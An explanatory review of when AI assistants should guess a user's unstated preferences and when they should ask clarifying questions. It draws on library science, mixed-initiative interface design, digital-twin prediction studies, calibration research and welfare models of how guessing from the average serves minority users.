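# When an AI should infer a user's unstated preference and when it should ask

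## Filling a gap in a request or asking about it

People who give an AI assistant a task nearly always leave something out, and the assistant must either guess what they want or ask. Librarians, interface designers and decision theorists worked on the same choice long before chatbots. The choice matters more now that assistants place orders, change files and send messages, because a wrong guess may take effect before anyone notices.

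Suppose a user tells an assistant to order dinner for Friday's team meeting of ten. The user does not specify the cuisine, whether anyone has an allergy, or whether the assistant may go over the usual budget. The cuisine is a matter of taste, and a mistake there is usually forgivable, since a team that hoped for Thai will still eat pizza. Whether anyone has an allergy is a fact that does not depend on the user's preferences. The user may not know about an allergy, and one wrong dish can put a colleague in hospital. Someone has to give permission to go over the budget, even if the assistant correctly predicts that the user would consent.

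The dinner order is an underspecified request, meaning that it leaves out something on which a good result depends. (It also leaves out the colour of the napkins, but no good result depends on that.) An unstated preference is what the user would want on a point that the request does not mention. To impute a preference is to fill it in with a guess and act on the guess. To elicit it is to find it out by asking the person, usually with a clarifying question. Several responses lie between the silent guess and the question, and for the dinner they run roughly as follows, from the one that demands least of the user beforehand to the one that demands most:

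1. Guess silently. The assistant orders Thai food for ten and reports that dinner is on its way.
2. State an assumption and go on. It places the same order and adds that it took the usual budget as the limit and assumed no allergies. The user can correct this until the kitchen starts cooking.
3. Deliver a draft and invite correction. It fills the basket and leaves the purchase to the user.
4. Offer a few options, say Thai, pizza or a mixed buffet, each with its price.
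5. Ask first, and order nothing until the answer comes.

The order is only rough, since checking a basket of forty dishes takes longer than answering a question about nuts. Some systems have written rules for choosing among such responses. The film-booking assistant in *MAESTRO* (2026) acts on a direct instruction or an explicit "choose for me". It suggests an option when a known preference points to a best match, and asks when several options remain and nothing the user said distinguishes them. If a user likes evening showings, the assistant suggests one but doesn't book it unless told to. Not everyone would want that rule, and *PrefIx* (2026) distinguishes users who prefer an agent to act without confirmation from users who would rather confirm once for a whole group of actions.

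### Why requests leave things out

Nobody could write a request that specifies everything. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares trying to do so to making the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was enlarged for accuracy until it was the size of the empire. A good request, like a usable map, leaves out most details. Problems arise when a request leaves out details that matter.

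Speakers leave much unsaid even when they could easily say more, and Clark and Brennan (1991) explain why in *Grounding in Communication*. Two people in conversation rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and believe they share. They also try to minimise their combined effort, so a speaker may say something unfinished and let the partner help. In one recorded exchange, a speaker gets stuck after "That tree has" and the listener supplies "tentworms". Typing takes more effort than speech, which favours short messages, but switching turns also takes more effort in writing, so people try to get more done in each message.

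How much understanding is enough depends on the purpose. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries read the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time, because a number that is nearly right is useless. An assistant can likewise work from a rough idea of the cuisine a user wants, but it needs to know the user's allergies exactly.

The user who types the dinner order may be relying on background knowledge that the assistant lacks. A colleague who organised last month's dinner remembers who cannot eat nuts and what the finance office thought of the bill. An assistant has these details only if it can find them in its records, and the user may not know whether it can.

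Other omissions have less to do with economy. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorted the gaps by what each system's design assumes about the user's mind. If any reasonable choice will do, systems commonly supply a default that the user can edit. If the user has a definite answer but hasn't said it, systems propose an interpretation to confirm or correct, show a small set of options, or ask a pointed question. If the user has no answer yet, systems ask open questions or produce candidates for the user to react to. The same omission can fit any of these cases. For example, a user who names no cuisine may not care, may be taking Thai for granted, or may never have thought about it. Ram and colleagues could code only what each design assumed, because a paper about a system does not reveal what its users had in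 mind, so their review does not show how often designers are right about the kind of gap they face.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports small studies of AI-generated screens in which people had some preferences they didn't state and formed others on the spot. Ten people reviewed ready-made screens, said what they would keep or change, and proposed 332 changes. In a later study, one of twelve participants wanted to merge some tabs but was "too lazy to edit that", and another thought they "would probably have been satisfied" if they hadn't seen alternatives. The figure of 332 needs some care, because people who have to look for changes will find them, including changes whose absence they would never have noticed.

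*DiscoverLLM* (2026) models conversations in which users have not yet formed some of their preferences. A user asks for a poem about an animal, reads a draft about a dog, and realises that the animal should be a pet. In this model, the user could not have asked for a pet before reading the draft. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) goes further, reviewing the experiments behind the view that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. In one experiment, people in a Las Vegas casino chose between an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, with some risk of a loss in both bets. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, yet 87 percent of those who had chosen the likelier, smaller win put a higher price on the other bet.

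The two questions about gambles should have revealed the same preference, but they didn't. Economists tried to eliminate the discrepancy and mostly failed, though it did disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Choosing a gamble is very different from choosing dinner, but the result matters to anyone who designs a question, because "Which of these three?" and "What would you like?" may lead to different meals. Ram and colleagues cite the clarifying question as an example of a system taking the initiative without shaping what the user wants. Slovic's evidence suggests that this is safest to assume when the user already had an answer before being asked.

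### From the reference desk to the language model

Librarians were the first to develop a method for asking about requests. Goldin (2026), in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer*, traces it to an 1876 paper that Samuel Swett Green, a librarian in Worcester, Massachusetts, gave at the founding meeting of the American Library Association. Green urged librarians to talk to visitors. This grew into the reference interview, a conversation in which a librarian finds out what a reader needs before searching for it.

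Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), gave the best-known account of why the interview is necessary. A need begins as a vague dissatisfaction, then becomes a rambling description in the person's head, and then a clear statement. The person often brings the librarian a fourth version, the "compromised" question, recast to fit what the library's files seem able to deliver. In one case, a request for a directory address turned into a search on molds. The librarian's skill lies in working back from the compromised question. The librarians Taylor interviewed thought it critical to learn why the person wanted the information, since people who cannot define what they want can often explain what they need it for. Asking about purpose would also help with the dinner. If an assistant learns that Friday's meeting is a farewell party, it knows more about the food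 and perhaps the budget. Taylor drew on long interviews with librarians in specialised libraries and had no counts of how often the first question misleads, so the account is better evidence of how the interview works than of how often it is needed.

Software designers have studied this problem as mixed initiative, in which person and machine can each take the next step. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out twelve principles for such interfaces and tried them in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it did nothing, asked, or filled in the appointment. One principle is to resolve important uncertainties by dialogue, while taking into account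 the risk of bothering the user needlessly. Another is "doing less" but doing it correctly. For example, when a message did not make the day clear, LookOut opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz linked this work to the psychologists' idea of common ground.

LookOut weighed one question at a time, whereas Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated elicitation as a sequence of decisions made without directly observing how much the user values each outcome. Each question imposes some burden, and each answer, which may be mistaken, changes the system's estimate of those values until the system stops asking and decides. A good decision seldom requires knowing all of the person's preferences. If no sushi restaurant delivers on Friday,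 the team's opinion of sushi does not matter. Boutilier also showed why a system should look ahead. Sometimes two answers would change the decision together but not separately, and a system that judges each question only by how much its own answer is expected to improve the decision will ask neither.

Web search researchers began studying clarifying questions seriously in 2019. A page of results can cover several interpretations of a query, but a conversational system can return only a few results, often just one, so it has more reason to ask. In early work, people wrote candidate questions for each query, and researchers focused on how to select a good one. Generating questions automatically was harder, partly because there were too few examples to learn from.

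Most current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. Earlier systems, as Ram and colleagues point out, matched what a user did against a limited set of plans or actions. LookOut, for example, had only to decide whether somebody wanted a calendar. A language model accepts any request in any words, and often has no list of possible intentions to check it against. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) base the decision to ask on two factors: how much the user values speed over care, and whether one reading of the request is clearly more likely than the others.

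To judge which reading dominates, an assistant starts from a prior, its estimate of what the user wants before the user has said anything on the point. An assistant that knows nothing about this team may still put a high probability on pizza, because so many office dinners are pizza. Whether it should act on that estimate depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that is 80 percent sure in each of a hundred cases is right in about eighty of them. An overconfident model is right less often than that, so it will skip questions it needed to ask.

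Testing such behaviour on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person and knows the hidden preference. M R and colleagues start with a detailed description of an image, remove some of the details and have a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary short request. The simulated user keeps the full description and answers only what the assistant asks, so the researchers can measure exactly how much of the missing information the assistant recovers. This setup also gives every missing detail an answer from the start, as a user's allergy would have, but real users often have no settled answer on matters of taste.

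### Asking too much and asking too little

An assistant can ask too many questions or too few. It asks too many when a user wants it to order dinner and it asks about cuisine, drinks, cutlery and delivery time until ordering by hand would have been quicker. The user delegated the task to avoid dealing with these details. The assistant could have found some of the answers in last month's order, and others don't matter to anyone.

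An assistant that asks too little might order satay with peanut sauce for someone who can't eat peanuts and report only that dinner is on its way. This failure is harder to notice than asking too much, because the assistant doesn't mention its guess and the user can't tell whether it was right until the food arrives.

An assistant can ask a needless question and guess when it should have asked, all in the same exchange. For example, it might ask which drinks the team would like but guess about the nuts. Telling it to ask more often or less often would not fix both mistakes.

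## Where a model's guess comes from and how accurate it is

### From a body of text to a single answer

A language model guesses what people want from what people have written. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that includes restaurant reviews, office emails and complaints about catering. To predict such text well, it has to learn which wishes are common and which go together. After the words "For the team dinner we ordered", it will give pizza a high probability, Thai food a lower one and oysters a very low one. This prior reflects what people write about, which only roughly matches what they want.

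Context then narrows the prior. Let w be a possible wish and c everything the model has to go on: the wording of the request, the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user. An ideal guesser would follow Bayes' rule:

P(w | c) ∝ P(w) × P(c | w)

A wish becomes more probable if people who have it would be likely to produce this context. Suppose half of all teams want pizza, 30 percent want Thai food and 20 percent want a buffet, and the user asks for "something a bit special". If one in ten teams that want pizza would phrase it that way, compared with four in ten that want Thai food and three in ten that want a buffet, the probabilities become 22 percent for pizza, 52 percent for Thai food and 26 percent for a buffet. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same framework. There,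 the model without personal information supplies the prior, and facts about a person should turn that prior into a distribution that fits them.

Two further steps tend to narrow the distribution towards one typical answer. After pretraining, developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes answers that please most raters more likely and answers that please only a few less likely. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, suggest this training as one possible reason why models playing particular people come out too sensible. In one vaccine scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine, but five of the models they tested refused it between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the time. They did not test this explanation, but a finding reported in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives it some support. Researchers using *Psych-201*,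 a set of behavioural tests, found that training after pretraining made models from several families match human behaviour less well.

The last step is decoding, which turns probabilities into words. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token, and at zero it picks the likeliest every time. At that setting, a model that gives Thai food a 52 percent probability can suggest it to everyone who asks for something a bit special.

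Choosing the most probable meal is a good way to guess. Always choosing Thai would be right for 52 percent of these users, whereas choosing each meal as often as its probability suggests would be right for only 39 percent. Peng and colleagues got their best results at temperature zero. But the order looks the same whether the model gave Thai food a probability of 52 percent or 99 percent, so the user cannot tell how uncertain the guess was.

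### Where common sense is enough

A guess from general knowledge works well when nearly everyone wants the same thing. If an assistant is ordering food for a meeting and its notes record that a colleague is allergic to nuts, it does not need to ask whether to leave out the satay or whether the food should arrive before the meeting ends. Any task involves many such preferences, and a user who had to confirm them all would give up on the assistant. The assistant can use common sense to decide what to do about an allergy it knows of, but not to find out whether anyone has one.

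When people's preferences differ, common sense helps a model guess them but still leaves many errors. In *TidyBot*, a study of household robots, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) gave a language model 96 written tidying-up scenarios, each with a set of objects and two to five places to put them. Using only common sense, the model put 45.6 percent of the objects where the user wanted them, compared with roughly 30 percent for random placement. Its mistakes were sensible, such as hanging a shirt in the closet when its owner keeps shirts in a drawer.

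The researchers then gave the model a few of the user's own choices, two objects for each place. Working directly from these examples, the model chose the right place for 78.5 percent of new objects. This rose to 91.2 percent when it first summarised the examples as a rule, such as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. With rules written by people, it reached 97.5 percent. A real robot using the method put away 85.0 percent of objects correctly, and its failures came from seeing and handling objects, not from choosing where they belonged.

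The model was a version of GPT-3, which newer models have long overtaken, so the exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest. The benchmark also favours rules, because its designers gave each imaginary household a consistent system, which many real households lack. Still, a handful of relevant choices improved the guess far more than general knowledge about homes did. Another advantage of a rule in plain words is that the assistant can show it to the user as a stated assumption.

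### What five hundred answers reveal about a person

In the tidying task, the examples and the new choices were of the same kind. An assistant often has to use whatever it knows about a user to answer a question on a different subject. Peng and colleagues tested this kind of inference with digital twins, here meaning language models that are each given a record of one person's answers and used to predict that person's answers to new questions.

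Their participants had already spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their circumstances, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people. They preregistered the studies, fixing the outcomes and the basic analysis in advance. The 164 outcomes ranged from willingness to share an article to the likelihood of applying for a particular job. Each twin, running on the model GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

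One measure of success was accuracy, the closeness of the twin's answer to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the distance is one sixth of the scale, so the accuracy is 0.833. The other measure was correlation across people, which shows, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

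| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers by the person | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The twins still missed by about a point and a half on average. The advantage of the 500 answers over the demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

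Guesses can be fairly accurate without distinguishing one person from another. For example, five colleagues rate their liking for spicy food at 2, 4, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. One assistant guesses 4 for everybody. It is off by one point on average, so its accuracy is 0.833. Its correlation is undefined because its guesses don't vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. A second assistant guesses 3, 5, 5, 6 and 7. Each guess is one point too high, so its accuracy is also 0.833, but its correlation is 1. Because its guesses rank the colleagues correctly, the second assistant could give the only mild dish to the person who likes spicy food least.

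High accuracy is easy to reach because scales are short and people's answers cluster. Two points picked at random on a line are, on average, a third of its length apart, so even random answers can score around two thirds. Knowing the usual answer brings most of the remaining gain. In one of the studies, which asked people how much they felt a lack of control, using the full record instead of demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

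That was an unusually good case. The average correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation between people.

The twins also relied on stereotypes. On average, their answers differed by 0.132 of the scale from those of a model given only demographic facts, and by 0.252 from those of the actual person. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some of this is to be expected from any careful predictor, since people's answers contain unpredictable quirks and slips. But the correlations show that the twins also failed to predict a great deal of variation that was not noise.

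Some errors had a consistent direction. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts, found targeted advertising less intrusive and answered more factual questions correctly. An assistant with the same bias would tend to underestimate how much a user minds being tracked.

The twins may have done poorly because the model used the 500 answers badly or because those answers lacked the information it needed. To find out, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional statistical method, separately for each outcome, using the same personal records plus other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even with data from 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had nobody's answers to the new question, did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people, so the language model used weak evidence fairly well. Other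 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1, whose best correlation under any setting was 0.232.

This is some of the best evidence for asking. If 500 answers on other subjects help so little in predicting a new one, an assistant will often learn more by asking one direct question.

### Why twins made from interviews score higher

A study that first appeared in 2024, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues), had much more favourable results. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then answered surveys as each of them. In the best-known result, these simulations, or "twins", scored 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own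 answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the twins got right. Twins made from demographic facts scored about 70 percent on the same measure.

This adjustment is reasonable because people do not always repeat their own answers, and a guess should not be expected to match them more often than they match themselves. But it raises every score, including that of a guesser who knows nothing about the individual. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and their unadjusted figures can be used to check this. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, people repeated 79.5 percent of their answers. Guessing the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, which becomes 75 percent when divided by people's own consistency.

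Demographic facts raised the figure only to 60.4 percent. The interview raised it to 69.4 percent, and the interview together with the person's other survey answers raised it to 72.8 percent. This is a better result for a rich personal record than Peng and colleagues found.

Part of the contrast comes from how the two groups calculated correlation. Park and colleagues' main figures for personality and for economic games compare each twin with its person across several traits or games. Suppose the people in an office rate pizza, salad and liver, and nearly all of them put pizza first and liver last. An assistant that guesses the same three ratings for everybody will correlate well with nearly every person, even though it can't tell who likes liver. Peng and colleagues compared people on one question at a time, which tests whether the twins capture how people differ from each other.

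Correlations within each person can be much higher than correlations across people. Park and colleagues had participants play five games with real money, such as deciding how much to give to a stranger. Twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.56 across the games within each person, but 0.04 across people within each game. Twins given the interview reached 0.48 and 0.11, and people's own repeated choices reached 0.90 and 0.44. The within-person figure is useful for tasks such as ranking dishes for one user, where it helps to know that people usually prefer pizza to liver. But it is little evidence of whether the assistant has understood that user in particular.

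However, the choice of measure cannot explain all of the difference. On survey questions with ordered answers, the twins given interviews and survey answers reached an estimated correlation of 0.64 across people, after an adjustment for coarse answer scales. That 0.64 is far above the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, and people's own retest reached 0.76. The newer model does not explain the difference either, since the change from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised survey accuracy by about four percentage points, whether the twins had little information or a lot.

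A likelier explanation is that the interview was more closely related to the survey questions. It covered people's life stories and their views on society, and the survey asks about work, religion, family and politics. The researchers removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The money games had less to do with what people had said about themselves, and the extra information did not make the twins more accurate at predicting choices in them. None of the twins predicted those choices better than guessing the average choice would have.

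Richer information also reduced the stereotyping. Park and colleagues found that a twin made from a short self-description agreed with a demographic stereotype 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. A twin made from both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the stereotype. It still made people's opinions too consistent with one another, as if their politics determined most of their other views. Its answers varied 87 percent as much as people's did, but the figure for a good conventional predictor was similar (85 percent), so the shortfall may not be the language model's fault.

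Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, although they collected the data before that. Their revised paper also reports the failures frankly.

### How far later twins move from the average

Other work from 2026 mostly finds that twins are closer to the average person than their scores suggest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that the original twins made from the 500-question survey reached 71.7 percent accuracy on held-out questions, about 88 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, but that such scores do not establish how far a twin can replace asking the person. Similarly, someone designing an assistant cannot tell from a good average score which questions it can safely skip.

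Zhang and Ma tested newer models on the same survey and found accuracy between 67.8 and 72.0 percent. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. Correlations within each person were much higher, as they were in the money games. We would expect this pattern if the models captured differences between questions much better than differences between people.

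A model can have a low average error and still be far off for some people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. Two smaller models that saw no posts had an average error of 0.47, slightly better than GPT-4 with the posts.

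The people in this sample were generally rather open, so a model that tends to describe everyone as open would score well without using the posts. The models tested were old or small, and stronger ones may infer more from the same posts. Comparison with a model given no information about the user is still useful, and any product that advertises how well it knows its users should have to report it.

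### What memory and past conversations add

Many assistants keep notes on their users or can search old conversations, but more history does not always improve a guess. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of each interview, survey accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. When they instead replaced the full transcript with a bullet-point summary, it fell to 68.7 percent. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full record did about as well. Di Cursi and colleagues saw no steady improvement as they added more of a person's posts.

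Relevance seems to matter more. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, the answers most closely related to the traits did nearly as well as the full record, and demographic facts did worse. How a system arranges the material may matter too. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) points out that the evidence on summaries is mixed, since a summary lost little in the interview study but did worse than the full transcript in an earlier test on the 500-question survey. The tidying robot did better with a summary than with the examples, presumably because summarizing them required stating what they had in common.

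A user's history most clearly helps a model predict their choices when it consists of earlier choices of the same kind. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports that models predicted more accurately whether a user would like or dislike comments written in Luxembourgish when given a longer record of that user's behaviour. For the team dinner, last month's order is probably more useful than a year of conversations about spreadsheets.

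Even a relevant memory can go out of date. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who starts out with a stated taste for savoury food. Some time afterwards she talks about trying bakeries in her area, and in the end she tells the assistant that she now likes sweet things too. An assistant that still recommends savoury food serves her badly, even though it remembers correctly what she first said. The researchers showed people dialogues like this and asked which reply they preferred. When the preference was clear and nothing contradicted it, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90.4 percent of the time. When the evidence had become ambiguous, they chose that reply only 8.5 percent of the time. Most then preferred an assistant that asked, checked whether the old preference still held, or offered options.

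Eight language models did not make this adjustment well. Their replies took a suitable approach in 83.1 percent of cases when the preference was clear, 36.9 percent when it was uncertain and 47.9 percent when the user had revised it. Three of the five approaches that Dey and colleagues distinguished counted as suitable under uncertainty, so a model that picked one at random would have scored 60 percent. The models most often went ahead on the old preference. Giving them a correct, structured history of the user's preferences made almost no difference. The users were simulated, and language models did the grading, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels.

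### Whether a model can tell that its guess is weak

A poor guess does less harm if the assistant can recognize that it is poor and ask instead. This depends partly on calibration, but a model can be perfectly calibrated without having any information about the person. If half of a hundred teams want pizza, a forecaster who gives every team a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one team from another. A better forecaster divides the teams into two equal groups, giving each team in the first a 90 percent chance and each team in the second a 10 percent chance, and those turn out to be the shares that want pizza. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more useful to whoever has to order.

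The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the team wanted pizza and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. A skill score measures the improvement over a forecast that ignores individual differences, which here is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

Park and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for the probability of each possible survey answer for 200 of their participants. The probabilities were well calibrated whether the model was given demographic facts, the interview, or the interview and survey answers. The skill scores were 0.03, 0.21 and 0.28, respectively. So even with only demographic facts, the probabilities accurately reflected how uncertain the model's guesses were. An assistant with only those facts could use such probabilities to decide when to ask,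 though it would have to ask often.

When the researchers ran the best-informed twins a second time, the twins repeated 95 percent of their survey answers but matched the person on only about 73 percent. People repeated about 80 percent of their own answers. A developer who used a model's consistency to estimate its confidence would therefore get an estimate much higher than its accuracy justifies.

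A model's confidence can also be estimated from the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. In the Luxembourgish test, these probabilities were an unreliable guide to accuracy. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) predicted likes more accurately than one with 3 billion, but its confidence matched its accuracy less well. With a longer history, predictions became more accurate but confidence fell. Further training on the task brought confidence much closer to accuracy and widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions. That training needs examples of what users actually liked, which an assistant facing a new kind of decision will not have.

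A model may act on a weak guess even when it can recognise that the guess is weak. Dey and colleagues gave their eight models four possible replies to choose from, two of them suitable. When the preference was uncertain, the models chose a suitable reply 82.4 percent of the time, more than twice as often as they wrote one themselves. In four of the smaller models, the researchers could also use the internal activity to tell whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised, with about 80 percent accuracy. Strengthening or removing that signal barely changed what the models wrote.

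Instructing models to take uncertainty into account did not reliably help. It often made them more cautious even when the user's preference was clear. For instance, showing them examples of good replies raised the share of suitable responses by 4.7 percentage points when the user had revised a preference, but lowered it by 3.4 points when the preference was established.

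## Who is served badly by a guess from the average or from a stereotype

Wrong guesses affect some users more than others. An assistant that always orders the most popular dinner will please people with common tastes and repeatedly disappoint the few whose tastes are rare. If it instead looks for signs of who the user is, such as a surname or a fondness for miso soup, it may guess from a stereotype and fail people whose tastes are unusual for their group. More data does not always protect them, since Peng and colleagues' digital twins relied on stereotypes even with 500 answers available.

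### What the best average guess costs a minority

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, describe the first problem with a small mathematical model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences that the request leaves out. A share α of users start with "no" on every point and the remaining 1 − α start with "yes" on every point. Each preference then flips with probability p, which is below one half, so users resemble the others in their cluster without matching them exactly. The assistant knows α and p but not which cluster a user belongs to. It may ask about k of the preferences, and it guesses the rest. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

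U = n − k − B

Answering a question lowers the user's utility by as much as a right guess raises it, so a user who answered all n questions would get a perfect result but a utility of zero.

Suppose that n = 10, α = 0.9 and p = 0.1. The request leaves out ten details of a dinner, nine users in ten belong to the larger cluster, and any one preference has a one in ten chance of departing from the cluster's. The formula then gives these expected utilities:

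| | Majority users | Minority users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| One question, answer followed | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| One question, answer ignored | 8.1 | 0.9 | 7.38 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it gives everyone the majority's dinner. It gets nine details right for a majority user and one for a minority user, for an average of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If it asks about one detail and infers the user's cluster from the answer, it is right nine times in ten. It then gets an average of 8.1 of the other nine details right when it has the correct cluster and 0.9 when it doesn't, so every user can expect it to get 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.38 of those nine right.

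An assistant that maximises users' average utility will not ask. Asking would raise a minority user's expected utility from 1 to 7.38, but it would lower each majority user's by 1.62, and there are nine majority users for every minority user.

The last row of the table shows how strong the prior is. Minority users are nine times as likely as majority users to give a minority-type answer, but majority users are nine times as common, so a user who gives that answer is equally likely to belong to either cluster. Following the answer and ignoring it therefore give the same average.

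The smaller the minority, the less likely asking is to beat guessing on average. If preferences never flipped, one answer would reveal the user's cluster for certain. If the request left out n details and a share α of users were in the majority, asking would give everyone a score of n − 1, while guessing would give an average of αn. Asking would therefore be better on average only if n(1 − α) were greater than 1. For a minority of one in ten, the request would have to leave out more than ten details, and for a minority of one in a hundred, more than a hundred.

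Asking can be worthwhile in longer tasks. With 30 details and p = 0.05, one question raises the average expected utility from 25.8 to 26.2 and a minority user's from 1.5 to 26.2. A second question raises the average to 26.3 but lowers the minority user's to 24.1, because the assistant defaults to the majority's dinner whenever the two answers conflict.

### Caring about inequality does not always mean asking more

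The average is only one possible goal. Park, Donahue and Raghavan also measured welfare as

W = E[U^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ)

where γ expresses aversion to inequality. At γ = 0, only the average counts. As γ grows, the lowest utilities count for more, until in the limit only the worst-off user matters. An assistant with a high γ hedges by giving a user some of what each cluster likes, much as a host who doesn't know the guests orders a mixed buffet.

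With two equal clusters, 10 or 25 preferences and p = 0.1, the best number of questions for such an assistant first rises with γ, then falls back to zero. However many answers the assistant collects, some possible user disagrees with all its remaining guesses, so asking doesn't help under a rule that considers only that user.

This measure also ignores who the worst-off users are. In the dinner example, guessing without asking leaves nine users in ten with an average of 9 and one in ten with an average of 1. Asking one question and following the answer leaves nine in ten with 8.1 and one in ten with 0.9, so asking lowers welfare at any γ. But the worst-off users are always the minority cluster when the AI guesses, whereas when it asks, they are the tenth of each cluster whose one answer happened to be untypical. Anyone who objects to the same people losing every time needs a measure that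 compares the groups.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan then tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and each question reduced utility by 0.3 of the value of a right guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, while asking only one or two did not add enough utility to offset that reduction. As aversion to inequality became strong, the best number of questions rose to nine, and then to all ten.

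That result comes from an assistant that always fills in the likeliest values. Everyone likes exactly two of the ten kinds, so an assistant could ask nothing, guess that each person likes none of them, and be right about eight. Everybody would have a utility of 8, whereas asking ten questions leaves everybody with 7. By this measure, guessing without asking is both fairer and better, even though the guess doesn't identify any food that a person would like. The data support the claim that the right number of questions depends on how much one minds inequality, but the number of matched preferences is a poor measure of whether people ate well.

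The model simplifies much else too. Real tastes rarely split into two opposite clusters, and real assistants don't know what share of users falls into each. An assistant that underestimates the size of a minority will ask even less than the model recommends. The model treats questions as equally burdensome for all users and all wrong guesses as equally bad, so serving peanuts to an allergic colleague counts as no worse than serving the wrong drink. Still, it shows that an unprejudiced assistant can serve a minority badly even when it has accurate statistics and uses them as well as possible.

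It also explains why such assistants tend to give similar outputs. Apart from random variation, an assistant that asks nothing gives the same dinner to everyone who sends the same request. In the worked example, fewer than a third of users want exactly that dinner, since even majority users differ from their cluster on one detail in ten. Choosing dinners at random would add variety, but Park, Donahue and Raghavan prove that it never gives higher welfare than the best fixed response. The assistant needs information about people to vary the dinners in ways that suit them, so variety can fall again when a very inequality-averse assistant stops asking.

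### What pooled ratings hide

So far the assistant has known how many people want each option. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that training real assistants can lose some of that information. Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Hidden context is anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It usually includes who made each choice, because developers pool everyone's ratings.

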